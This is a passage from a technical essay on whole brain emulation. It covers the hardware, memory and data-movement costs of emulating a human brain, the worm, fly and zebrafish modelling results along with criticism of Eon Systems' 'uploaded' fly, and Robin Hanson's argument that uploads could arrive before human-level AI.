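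Mandelbaum's last worry is that someone who thinks of themselves as energetic or calm might not survive as an upload that lacked that trait. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an opposing view, that identity depends on long-term memories and personality stored in the brain, while hormones and moods are temporary. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a stable temperament could depend on receptor levels that a detailed scan might record.

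### Whether the brain has separable levels

A more basic objection is that the brain may lack the scale separation that emulation depends on, meaning a level below which the details stop mattering. Computers have this separation because engineers design it in, but nobody designed the brain, and its levels affect one another. During learning, for example, spikes let calcium into a synapse, and the calcium sets off chemical reactions that change how later spikes travel.

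A 2009 post in The New Atlantis replies that if a computer can reproduce the mind, some layered description of the mind must exist. That may be true, but the only accurate description might be at the level of molecules, which would not help an engineer. The post also asks whether small errors in each unit would cancel out or build up into large differences in behaviour.

Brains seem to tolerate a good deal of error. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak. Synapses often fail to pass on a signal. *Fast Recruitment of Recurrent Inhibition in the Cat Visual Cortex* estimates average release probabilities of 0.67 to 0.83 per site, so a site would fail on about one in three to one in six spikes. In the simulations by Fyon and colleagues, circuits produced the right gait despite fivefold differences in their ion currents. One commenter on the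 New Atlantis post concluded that neurons are too noisy for exact biological accuracy to matter.

But random noise does less harm than a systematic mistake in a model, because independent errors partly cancel. If 10,000 equally strong synapses each have an independent random error of 30%, the error in their total is about $30\%/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.3\%$. If a modeller makes every synapse 5% too strong, the total is 5% too high, however many synapses there are. Recovery from brain damage also depends partly on relearning, which a frozen emulation cannot do.

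The evidence from damage is therefore stronger for the claim that an approximate brain can still think than for the claim that it would keep learning like the original. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, can leave a person able to talk but unable to form new memories. A modest chemical change can evidently disrupt the slow processes that form memories while sparing the fast ones that support speech.

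Of the disputed details, neuromodulation has the strongest case for inclusion, because a model without it would be stuck in one state, or in a state that never occurs in a real brain. The case for glia is much less developed. Mandelbaum mentions them only in passing, and Zanichelli and colleagues list their importance as unresolved. Nobody has shown whether an emulation would work without them.

Modellers probably need to measure some molecules but not simulate each one. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, while ion channels can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to supply numbers for simpler neuron models rather than to run a brain. The exception may be long-term learning, where the molecular machinery could turn out to be too complicated for a simple rule. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that researchers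 should settle these questions in worms, fish and flies, by building models with and without a given detail and seeing which better predicts the animal's behaviour.

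## The computing power, memory and communication an emulation needs

Suppose researchers had a complete scan and correct rules for every neuron and synapse. They could then estimate the cost of running the emulation with one multiplication, done once for the neurons and once for the synapses:

$$\text{operations per second} = \text{number of items} \times \text{operations per update} \times \text{updates per second}$$

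An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

### What one neuron costs

The cheapest common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that Lu and colleagues used. To run it, a computer moves the voltage forward by a small time step $\Delta t$:

$$V(t+\Delta t)=V(t)+\frac{\Delta t}{C}\Big[I(t)-g\,\big(V(t)-V_{\text{rest}}\big)\Big]$$

If the computer calculates $\Delta t/C$ in advance, this takes five operations, plus a check on whether the neuron has reached its threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond.

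In a five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, the voltage $V_k$ of each compartment $k$ depends on several currents:

$$C\frac{dV_k}{dt}=I_k-g_{\text{Na}}m^3h(V_k-E_{\text{Na}})-g_{\text{K}}n^4(V_k-E_{\text{K}})-g_L(V_k-E_L)+g_a(V_{k-1}-V_k)+g_a(V_{k+1}-V_k)$$

The three middle terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ describe how far the ion channels have opened, and each has its own equation. The last two terms describe the current flowing to the neighbouring compartments. The computer therefore tracks 20 changing numbers per neuron instead of one. With suitable channels, a dendrite can respond differently from the cell body. According to the survey's accompanying data, this model takes 345 operations per 0.1-millisecond step, or 3,450 per millisecond.

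Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how small the time steps must be for accurate results. They found that, with those steps, the Izhikevich model needs about as much computation as a single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment, although by the usual operation counts it needs far less. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron still needed the least.

### Why the 2008 estimates span 15 orders of magnitude

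Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. The rows below give some of the estimates in that range.

| Level | Items to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | $10^{13}$ connections | 1 | $10^2$ | $10^{15}$ |
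| 4. Spiking network | $10^{15}$ connections | 10 | $10^3$ | $10^{19}$ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | $10^{15}$ compartments | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{22}$ |
| 6. Metabolites | $10^{18}$ concentrations | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 9. Placement of protein complexes | $10^{21}$ quantities | $10^3$ | $10^6$ | $10^{30}$ |
| 10. Single molecules | $10^{25}$ molecules | $10^3$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{43}$ |

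(The roadmap prints $10^{18}$ for level 4, a tenth of the product of its own factors.)

Between levels 3 and 9, the number of items grows by a factor of $10^8$, the work per update by $10^3$ and the update rate by $10^4$. Multiplied together, these factors give the whole range of $10^{15}$. Simulating single molecules would add another 13 orders of magnitude, so the range usually quoted applies only if that isn't necessary.

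Some much lower estimates are of the computing power needed to do the brain's work by any efficient method. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, compared the retina with computer programs that do similar image processing, then scaled up to the whole brain and got about $10^{14}$ instructions a second. An emulation has to do the work the way the brain does it, which will probably take far more computing power.

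### The two scenarios of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed the question to two reference cases. The simple one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades in a fixed pattern. The detailed one uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and the Tsodyks–Markram model of short-term plasticity.

Both cases leave out neuromodulation, glia and long-term plasticity, so even the detailed one is a frozen emulation. It also models each neuron in far less detail than level 5 of the roadmap, which assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments.

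For a human brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, updated 10,000 times a second, the detailed case comes to:

| Part | Number | Operations per update | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | $8.6\times10^{10}$ | 345 | $3.0\times10^{17}$ |
| Synapses | $1.7\times10^{14}$ | 8 | $1.36\times10^{19}$ |
| Total | | | $1.4\times10^{19}$ |

Synapses account for 98% of the computing, although each one takes little. Their number is one of the less certain inputs, since reliable counts for a whole human brain are hard to find.

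Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would take

$$\frac{1.4\times10^{19}}{6.7\times10^{13}}\approx 200{,}000\ \text{chips}.$$

Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare the requirement with xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a theoretical peak above $10^{20}$ operations a second. But that peak relies on circuits built to multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, which is what language models need. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a simulation would mostly have to use the chips' general-purpose circuits. The cluster can perform $6.7\times10^{18}$ operations a second on those circuits, about half the requirement.

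### Computing only when spikes occur

Most of those operations accomplish nothing. If a neuron fires once a second, a time-based simulation updates each of its synapses 10,000 times to register one spike. Between spikes, the synapse's variables just decay along a known curve:

$$x(t)=x(t_0)\,e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}$$

An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using this formula to calculate its value at that moment directly. That takes about 100 operations per spike, instead of 80,000 per second.

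The neurons don't benefit in the same way, because Hodgkin–Huxley voltages change continuously and have no such shortcut. If neurons fire $r$ times a second on average, the total becomes

$$3.0\times10^{17}+(1.7\times10^{14}\times100)\,r.$$

At one spike a second this is about $3.2\times10^{17}$, or 4,700 chips. At ten spikes a second it is $4.7\times10^{17}$, or 7,000 chips.

Zanichelli and colleagues' operation counts imply that event-driven synapses could cut the computation for the detailed case of a human brain by at most about 47-fold, less than the "several orders of magnitude" they claim. Even if the synapses needed no computation, the neurons would still need $3.0\times10^{17}$ operations a second.

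In practice the saving would be smaller. A spike has to reach about 2,000 synapses scattered through memory, many of them on other chips, and these chips handle scattered memory access badly. If the saving were only 10-fold, the arithmetic would take about 20,000 chips. Long-term plasticity might double that number, although many learning rules add little computation because they only update synapses after spikes or every few minutes.

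### The memory sum

An event-driven simulation can skip updating silent synapses, but it still has to store them. In the detailed case, each synapse takes about 16 bytes: 12 for its changing state and 4 for the address of the neuron it connects to. Long-term plasticity adds perhaps another 16 bytes to record recent activity and changes in progress. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

| What the chips store | Bytes per synapse | Total | H100s |
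|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed case, 32-bit numbers | 16 | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| With long-term plasticity | 32 | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| The same, with all state in 16-bit numbers | 18 | 3.1 petabytes | 38,000 |
| The same, without the weakest half of the synapses | 18 | 1.5 petabytes | 19,000 |

The survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives one to three petabytes, which fits the first row because it leaves out long-term plasticity.

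A learning emulation therefore needs roughly three to five petabytes, or 37,500 to 62,500 chips by simple division. 10,000 or 20,000 chips would be enough only if modellers cut the total to one or two petabytes by deleting the weakest 50 to 90% of synapses. This idea has some basis, because a minority of strong synapses accounts for much of the total strength. But nobody has tested it on a detailed brain simulation, and it is risky for an upload because some of the person's memories may depend on the weak synapses. The safer estimate is about 40,000 to 70,000 chips.

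Existing software supports the same conclusion. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte chip. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would fill about 67,000 chips. They calculate that their method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the European supercomputer JUPITER.

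Larger simulations have run on less memory by not storing the synapses. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{15}$ synapses on 27 processors. His program regenerated the random connections each time it needed them, and took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. Golosio and colleagues note that the human-scale model by Lu and colleagues did not store individual synapses either. This method only works when a formula can produce the wiring. An upload's wiring comes from one person's brain, so the computer has to store all of it.

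### Moving the data

The chips also have to read what they store. A time-based simulation reads every synapse at every step:

$$1.7\times10^{14}\times16\ \text{bytes}\times10^4=2.7\times10^{19}\ \text{bytes a second}.$$

An H100 reads about three trillion bytes a second, so this memory traffic would take nine million chips, 45 times as many as the arithmetic needs. Even if reusing data cut the traffic tenfold, it would still take 900,000 chips. Event-driven computing therefore matters even more for memory traffic than for arithmetic.

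With it, and one spike a second, the traffic falls to about $1.1\times10^{16}$ bytes a second. Scattered reads might reach only 10 to 30% of a chip's top speed, so handling this traffic would take 12,000 to 36,000 chips, fewer than storage requires. But at three spikes a second and 10% of top speed, it would take over 100,000 chips, and traffic would again be the main constraint.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a large computer would be able to hold the whole model within the foreseeable future, and that processing speed was the more serious obstacle. But *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of AI hardware rose 60,000-fold, while the speed of reading memory rose 100-fold and the speed of links between chips 30-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

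Chip designers can add arithmetic by packing in smaller transistors and using less precise numbers. Moving data on and off the processor requires wires, and the processor's edges have limited room for them. Longer wires also take more time and energy. Chip makers have had little reason to limit arithmetic, because many profitable tasks reuse each number many times once it is on the chip. According to *FengHuang* (2025), memory speed per operation has fallen over successive generations of AI chips. One remedy is to stack memory directly on the processor, which *AI+HW 2035* (2026) calls essential.

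Slow memory holds back brain simulations more than most programs, because they do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. Cremonesi and Schürmann's *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (2020) found that memory speed and delays between machines were key bottlenecks for every kind of neuron model they studied. Golosio and colleagues identify sending spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. Their model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, with only 4.1 million neurons, ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 chips.

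Delays also limit how fast an upload could think. At normal speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to finish each step and exchange spikes. With 68,000 chips, the neurons' arithmetic takes about 6.5 microseconds, so running several times faster than normal looks possible. At 100 times normal speed, the chips would have one microsecond per step, which is too short for the arithmetic and about as long as a single message takes to cross the network.

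### What neuromorphic chips offer

Neuromorphic chips, such as those in SpiNNaker, are designed around spikes. Many keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do little work while neurons are silent, which reduces energy use and data traffic. Intel's Hala Point system, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses.

About 75 Hala Point systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but matching the brain's synapses would take more than 1,300. Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 2,000 in the brain estimate used here.

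Most neuromorphic systems also use simple neurons. *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware*, from the University of Manchester, describes Hodgkin–Huxley and multi-compartment neurons running on SpiNNaker and a prototype of its successor, so detailed models are possible. However, they need more computation, and because their voltages change continuously, they lose much of the advantage of computing only at spikes. Neuromorphic chips could make emulation more efficient once researchers know which neuron model they need, but building a model into hardware before then is risky.

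### Whether hardware is the limit

The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* projected that the world would have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 68,000 chips each, that would be enough for nearly 600 detailed, learning emulations, or about six if emulations got 1% of the chips. The comparison is rough, because H100 equivalence mainly measures arithmetic rather than memory. Colossus had enough memory for one such emulation when it had 100,000 chips. Renting 68,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $136,000 an hour.

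More biological detail would change the answer quickly:

| Assumption | H100s for arithmetic alone | Share of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 compartments per neuron, event-driven synapses | 440,000 | 1% |
| Level 5 as the roadmap defined it | 150 million | Nearly 4 times |
| Level 6, with metabolites | 150 billion | Nearly 4,000 times |

These figures also cover only running a finished model. Researchers would first have to fit the model to data, which could mean running it many times with different settings. Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much computation this would take.

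If each neuron needs between five and a few hundred compartments, the hardware for a first human emulation exists or soon could, although someone would still have to write event-driven software that works across tens of thousands of chips. If an emulation must track the chemistry inside every compartment, today's hardware could not run it. In either case, the shortage of data is the more immediate obstacle, because nobody has a wiring map of a human brain.

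## What emulations of worms, fish and flies have shown

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published a map of their wiring in 1986. Any modern computer could run a model of that size, but nobody has faithfully emulated the worm, because for most of the time since 1986 researchers could not measure what its neurons do.

### The worm

The 1986 map recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 contacts with muscles. Like any connectome, it left out the strength of each connection. To measure a worm neuron's voltage directly, an experimenter has to hold the worm still and cut through its tough outer layer, and can record only one or a few cells at a time. Fluorescent imaging works in a moving worm, but the neurons shift and deform as it crawls, which makes them hard to tell apart with software. One of the larger datasets covers about 150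 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, at fewer than two images a second.

Much of the worm's signalling also bypasses its synapses. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift to distant cells, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often did not flow as expected from the wiring, because of signalling outside synapses.

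OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project begun in 2011, tried to simulate the whole animal anyway. Its software can represent neurons as simple points or as detailed multi-compartment cells, and it connects them to a simulated body with muscles. Recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team estimated many values from similar channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version the project described in 2018, signals travelled only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm could not respond to what it touched or smelled. Finding food, seeking a comfortable temperature and learning remained future goals.

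BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, is one of the newer models that close this loop between brain, body and surroundings. It reproduces some basic sensory processing and the worm's zigzag movement. This is an advance on OpenWorm, but it covers only a small part of what a worm does. Real worms also sleep, search for mates and learn to avoid harmful smells.

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the early projects started before anyone had the tools to record and stimulate enough neurons, which makes the long delay weaker evidence against emulation. The delay is still strong evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough to emulate even one of the smallest nervous systems.

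### The fly brain model of 2024

A fruit fly's brain has over 400 times as many neurons as a worm's whole nervous system, yet a very simple model of it has made better predictions. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used 127,400 point neurons with identical electrical properties and connected them according to the map of one female fly. Two equations govern each neuron $i$:

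$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T},\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's voltage, $g_i$ is the input it has recently received, $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds. When another neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ changes by

$$w_{ji}=\pm\,0.275\ \text{mV}\times(\text{number of synapses from } j \text{ to } i).$$

The sign is positive if $j$ is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. Software predicted each neuron's type from the microscope images. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. In these equations, a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Connections with fewer synapses need several spikes in quick succession.

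The 0.275 millivolts per synapse is the model's only fitted number. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The other values came from the map, the predicted neurotransmitters and earlier studies of flies.

In a typical run, they made some sensory neurons fire for one simulated second and noted which other neurons responded. They compared the results with experiments on living flies, including many in which they switched neurons on or off with light. In the largest test, the model predicted whether activating each of 106 types of neuron in and around the brain's feeding region would make a fly extend its proboscis.

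| Model's prediction | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| No extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types had no effect, so always answering "no extension" would have scored 87%. The model also found 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm, which is better evidence of its ability than the overall score.

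Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and antennal grooming, and 91% agreed with experiments. Without the large test, the figure was 84%.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had linked to attraction to low levels of salt, would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both points. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this. Counting the synapses on that cell would not have revealed such a large difference in their effects.

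The result also depended on the real wiring. Simulated sugar always activated MN9 when the connection strengths were correct, but in only 1 of 100 simulations when Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled them.

The model was less sensitive to its fitted number than to its assumption that glutamate, a common neurotransmitter, is always inhibitory. Changing the number by 30% in either direction reduced accuracy only to 85% or 88%. Making glutamate excitatory instead stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding in the model and raised false alarms in the 106-type test from 1% to 16%.

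Two of the model's errors have likely explanations in what it leaves out:

- **Baseline firing.** Simulated neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model wrongly predicted that a type called Phantom would not trigger feeding. Phantom may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which would normally hold the feeding circuit back.
- **Neuromodulation.** The model also failed on a type called Usnea. Blocking a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing it, which suggests that it relies on signals missing from the model.

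The model also omits gap junctions, neuron shapes, learning, and internal states such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues warn that its absolute firing rates are probably wrong and that only broad differences between conditions are meaningful.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that wiring, together with whether each connection excites or inhibits, can explain how a brain turns a sensation into an action. The evidence covers two fairly simple responses that neuroscientists had already studied in detail, and does not show that the same model could produce a fly's behaviour over an hour.

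### Eon Systems' "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is now head of engineering, connected this brain model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026) announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling the fly "a real uploaded animal" and thanking advisers including Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats.

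Two days later Eon Systems published a more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The simulation alternates between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Touch and taste in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. A few of the model's output neurons then adjust separate programs, called controllers, that move the body.

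| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What the controllers or body model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Forward speed, from a neuron called oDN1 | Coordinated leg movements, learned by imitating real flies |
| Turning | Direction, from neurons DNa01 and DNa02 | The leg movements that turn the body |
| Grooming | The signal to groom, from antennal descending neurons | The movements of the front legs |
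| Feeding | The signal to feed, from MN9 | The simulated body |

So the brain model influenced when the fly groomed or ate, where it turned and how fast it went, but did not compute its leg movements. In a real fly, much of that computation happens in the nerve cord, which the model did not include. More than 1,000 neurons carry signals from a fly's brain to the cord, and Eon Systems used only a handful of them. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body. The fly also had simulated vision, but the company describes it as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour.

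Andregg's announcement also said that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". That number matches the result of the 164 tests that Shiu and colleagues ran on the earlier model, which had no body. Many of those tests checked whether a particular neuron would respond, rather than what the fly would do. The company's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the fly in the video. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* correctly attributes its figure to the earlier model, but gives it as 95%, which may come from the 106-type test.

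Independent neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, whose research the demonstration drew on, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar point in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd model that connected a worm's simulated nervous system to a fly's body. They left the worm network fixed and trained additional networks between it and the body. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful behaviour, and produced a model that walked like a fly.

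The comparison is inexact. The Transmitter reported that Eon Systems had also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but the company says it chose the links by hand and used controllers that imitate flies. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* for the journal eLife agreed with its warning but criticised the lack of controls. One wanted Brunton's group to replace the worm's wiring with a random network, and two noted that worm circuits already produce rhythms, which might have helped with walking.

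But under either description of the method, the critics are right that a realistic walk tells us little about the brain model if another program supplies the steps. The grooming and feeding signals are better supported, because Shiu and colleagues had already tested the circuits that produce them. The company has not published a test of steering towards food with shuffled wiring, so it is unclear how much the real connectome contributed to that behaviour.

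Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg acknowledged that the simulated fly also cannot form long-term memories.

### Predicting a zebrafish's brain activity

Larval zebrafish are small and transparent, so a microscope can record most of the brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test for models, based on a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish. During the recording, the fish watched moving patterns, flashes and other images. The fish could move its tail but not its head, which was fixed in place, and the images responded to its attempts to swim.

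A model receives either about 4 seconds or about 4 minutes of recorded activity and has to predict the next 30 seconds. Each step is 0.914 seconds, so it makes 32 predictions for every neuron. The score for predictions $h$ steps ahead is the average error:

$$\text{MAE}_h=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat A^{\,t}_{h,n}-A^{\,t}_{h,n}\right|$$

$\hat A$ is the predicted activity, $A$ is the recorded activity, $N$ is the number of neurons and $T$ is the set of starting times in the test. Activity is the change in a cell's brightness relative to its baseline. The models train on 70% of the recording for eight of the nine kinds of image, and the ninth kind is used only for testing.

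Most models beat simple guesses, such as assuming that each neuron will stay at its recent average. But when the first models had only 4 seconds of context, more than half of their runs did worse at the end of the 30-second window than a simple method that repeats each neuron's average response to the same image.

The most important result for emulation is that, with 4 minutes of context, a model that treated every neuron separately did about as well as models that could combine information from many neurons. A brain works by neurons affecting one another, so a model can apparently score well on this test while ignoring most of what an emulation has to reproduce. With short context, a network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video did best, especially when predicting one step ahead. Lückmann and Januszewski (2025), in *Improving brain models with ZAPBench*, suspect that it benefited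 from seeing the cells' relative positions.

AI systems now design some of the competing models. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used a language model to write and repeatedly improve prediction programs, and report expert-level performance on ZAPBench. A model designed by the AI system in *Aster* (2026) then matched the best human-made model's error of 0.0182 when predicting one step ahead from a short context, using 1/190 of the computing power.

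Nobody knows the lowest possible error, so it is hard to judge how good 0.0182 is. Even a perfect model would make some mistakes, because synapses release neurotransmitter partly at random and the fish may have sensed things that the researchers did not control.

The same fish may soon provide a better test. After recording the fish's brain activity, researchers imaged the brain with an electron microscope and began tracing its wiring. When they finish, modellers will be able to check whether knowing the wiring improves predictions of that fish's brain activity.

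### How to test whether a copy is faithful

One proposed test compares a model's error with the brain's own variability. If a fish responds differently each time it sees the same flash, it is fair not to require a model to match any one response exactly, but a poor model can pass this test.

Suppose a neuron's response to a flash is a fixed average plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two recordings of the same neuron will differ by an average of

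$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx1.13\,\sigma.$$

A model that predicts the fixed average every time will have a mean error of only

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx0.80\,\sigma.$$

By this measure, the model's constant output matches the recording more closely than other activity from the same brain does. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring whether predicted activity fluctuates realistically over time.

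A second test is to stimulate or silence neurons and see whether the model responds as the animal does. This test is harder to pass just by learning patterns, as long as it uses interventions that the model wasn't fitted to. The fly model has passed a limited version involving 106 types of neuron. The measurements by Randi and colleagues could provide a much broader test for worm models.

The "embodied Turing test" instead measures whether a model in a simulated or robotic body behaves like the real animal across a range of situations. This could reveal failures that brief recordings miss, such as an inability to learn or to respond differently when hungry. But the worm-fly hybrid shows how easily a system can pass part of the test for the wrong reasons. A good test would need to cover many kinds of behaviour, including responses to unfamiliar situations, and compare the system with a copy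 whose wiring has been shuffled.

Of the three, stimulation is the most informative about emulation because it tests causes directly. But a model could respond correctly for a second and still drift into unnatural behaviour over an hour, so researchers would also need behavioural tests. Zanichelli and colleagues call for both and note that the field has no standard criteria.

### What success in a fly would mean for mammals

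A fly emulation that passed all these tests would show that the basic idea works in at least one animal, and researchers could use it to find out which biological details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues think it would help justify the much larger cost of mapping a mammal.

A successful fly emulation would not show that the same method works in a mouse, which has about 500 times as many neurons. Models of mammalian neurons might need details that a fly model can leave out. Checking a mouse emulation would also be much harder, because researchers can record only a small fraction of a mouse's neurons at once.

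The fly results also provide little evidence about whether an individual's brain can be copied. Shiu and colleagues took the wiring for their model from one fly but tested its predictions on others. This worked because the circuits for feeding and grooming are similar from fly to fly. An upload would have to reproduce what makes one person's brain different from another's, including what that person has learned.

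Researchers could test this in flies first. They could train a fly to avoid a particular smell, scan its brain, and check that a model built from the scan also avoids the smell while a model of an untrained fly does not. The current fly model would not work for this test, because it gives every synapse the same strength and would miss any memory stored in differences in strength.

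## Hanson's argument that uploads could come first, and the replies

Nobody can yet emulate even a fly faithfully, so the case for uploads arriving before human-level AI depends on AI being even further away. Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, had spent nine years in AI research when he made that case in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He later expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being his word for an upload.

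### The argument of 1994

Hanson's reasoning has five premises:

1. Designing an intelligent system from scratch may be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt.
2. Computers keep improving in the meantime, so hardware as powerful as a brain will probably exist before anyone can program it to be intelligent.
3. Researchers can learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, while still ignorant of how the whole brain is organised.
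4. They can take a brain apart and record each unit, its internal state and its connections.
5. A computer that runs good enough models of all the units, connected as in the original, will act as the original brain did.

If all five hold, people could copy human intelligence into a computer before they know how to design it. Hanson compared this to porting software, which means moving an existing program to a new language or type of machine. An engineer can port an old payroll program by translating its instructions one at a time, without knowing the tax law needed to write a new one. Hanson thought AI researchers were trying to write a new program, while uploading would only require porting an existing one.

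Most of the essay is conditional. It opens with "what if", and Hanson concedes in a footnote that many AI researchers disagreed with his impression that AI was so hard. But he also made a forecast, calling the scenario "rather likely".

He supported premise 3 with an argument from physics. Brains obey ordinary local laws and stay stable under small disturbances, so he thought a good enough model of each unit must exist, "though it may be hard to find". He did not assume that wiring alone would be enough. He expected early attempts to get some details wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, and thought that most of the resulting minds would go mad or attempt suicide.

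Even if every premise is true, it only follows that uploads could come first. An upload needs hardware, unit models and a scan, so it has to wait for the slowest of the three:

$$T_{\text{upload}}=\max(T_{\text{hardware}},\,T_{\text{models}},\,T_{\text{scan}})$$

Here each $T$ is an arrival date, and uploads come first only if $T_{\text{upload}}$ is earlier than the arrival of human-level AI. In the essay, Hanson asks readers to imagine that good unit models appear in the gap between the arrival of brain-scale hardware and that of human-level AI, but he does not estimate how long the gap will last. In later work, he tried to show that it would last for centuries.

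### Extrapolating from researchers' estimates

From about 2012, Hanson ran an informal survey of experienced AI researchers he met. He asked how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Typical answers were 5 to 10%, and most of the researchers had noticed no acceleration. If 20 years covers a fraction $p$ of the distance, the whole distance takes $20/p$ years:

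$$\frac{20}{0.10}=200\qquad\qquad\frac{20}{0.05}=400$$

*The Age of Em* relies on this extrapolation, and Hanson's later blog post *Researcher returns diminish* repeats the figure of two to four centuries for a typical subfield.

When surveys ask AI researchers for a date, they often say 40 or 50 years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explained why he distrusts such answers. In one survey, researchers expected computers to be able to do nearly everything in about half the time they expected it to take for most people to lose their jobs. Yet employers would presumably use computers that could do everything more cheaply. Hanson thinks people are overconfident about distant, abstract events because they neglect the messy details. He trusts researchers more on the last 20 years of their own subfield, which they have seen firsthand.

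An average wait of 200 years doesn't by itself rule out AI next year. Suppose AI will arrive through a single discovery that is equally likely every year. The chance that it comes within 30 years is then

$$1-e^{-30/200}\approx 14\%.$$

If AI instead requires many small advances, the lucky and unlucky ones mostly cancel out. Hanson suggested that the wait might then be 10% shorter or longer than the average, which makes it almost impossible for AI to arrive within 30 years. He argued that innovation usually works this way. In every academic field, the most cited papers account for a fairly small part of all citations, and locomotives improved in many modest steps. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go, was an unusually large step, but thought it was in line with the previous 70 years of computer science.

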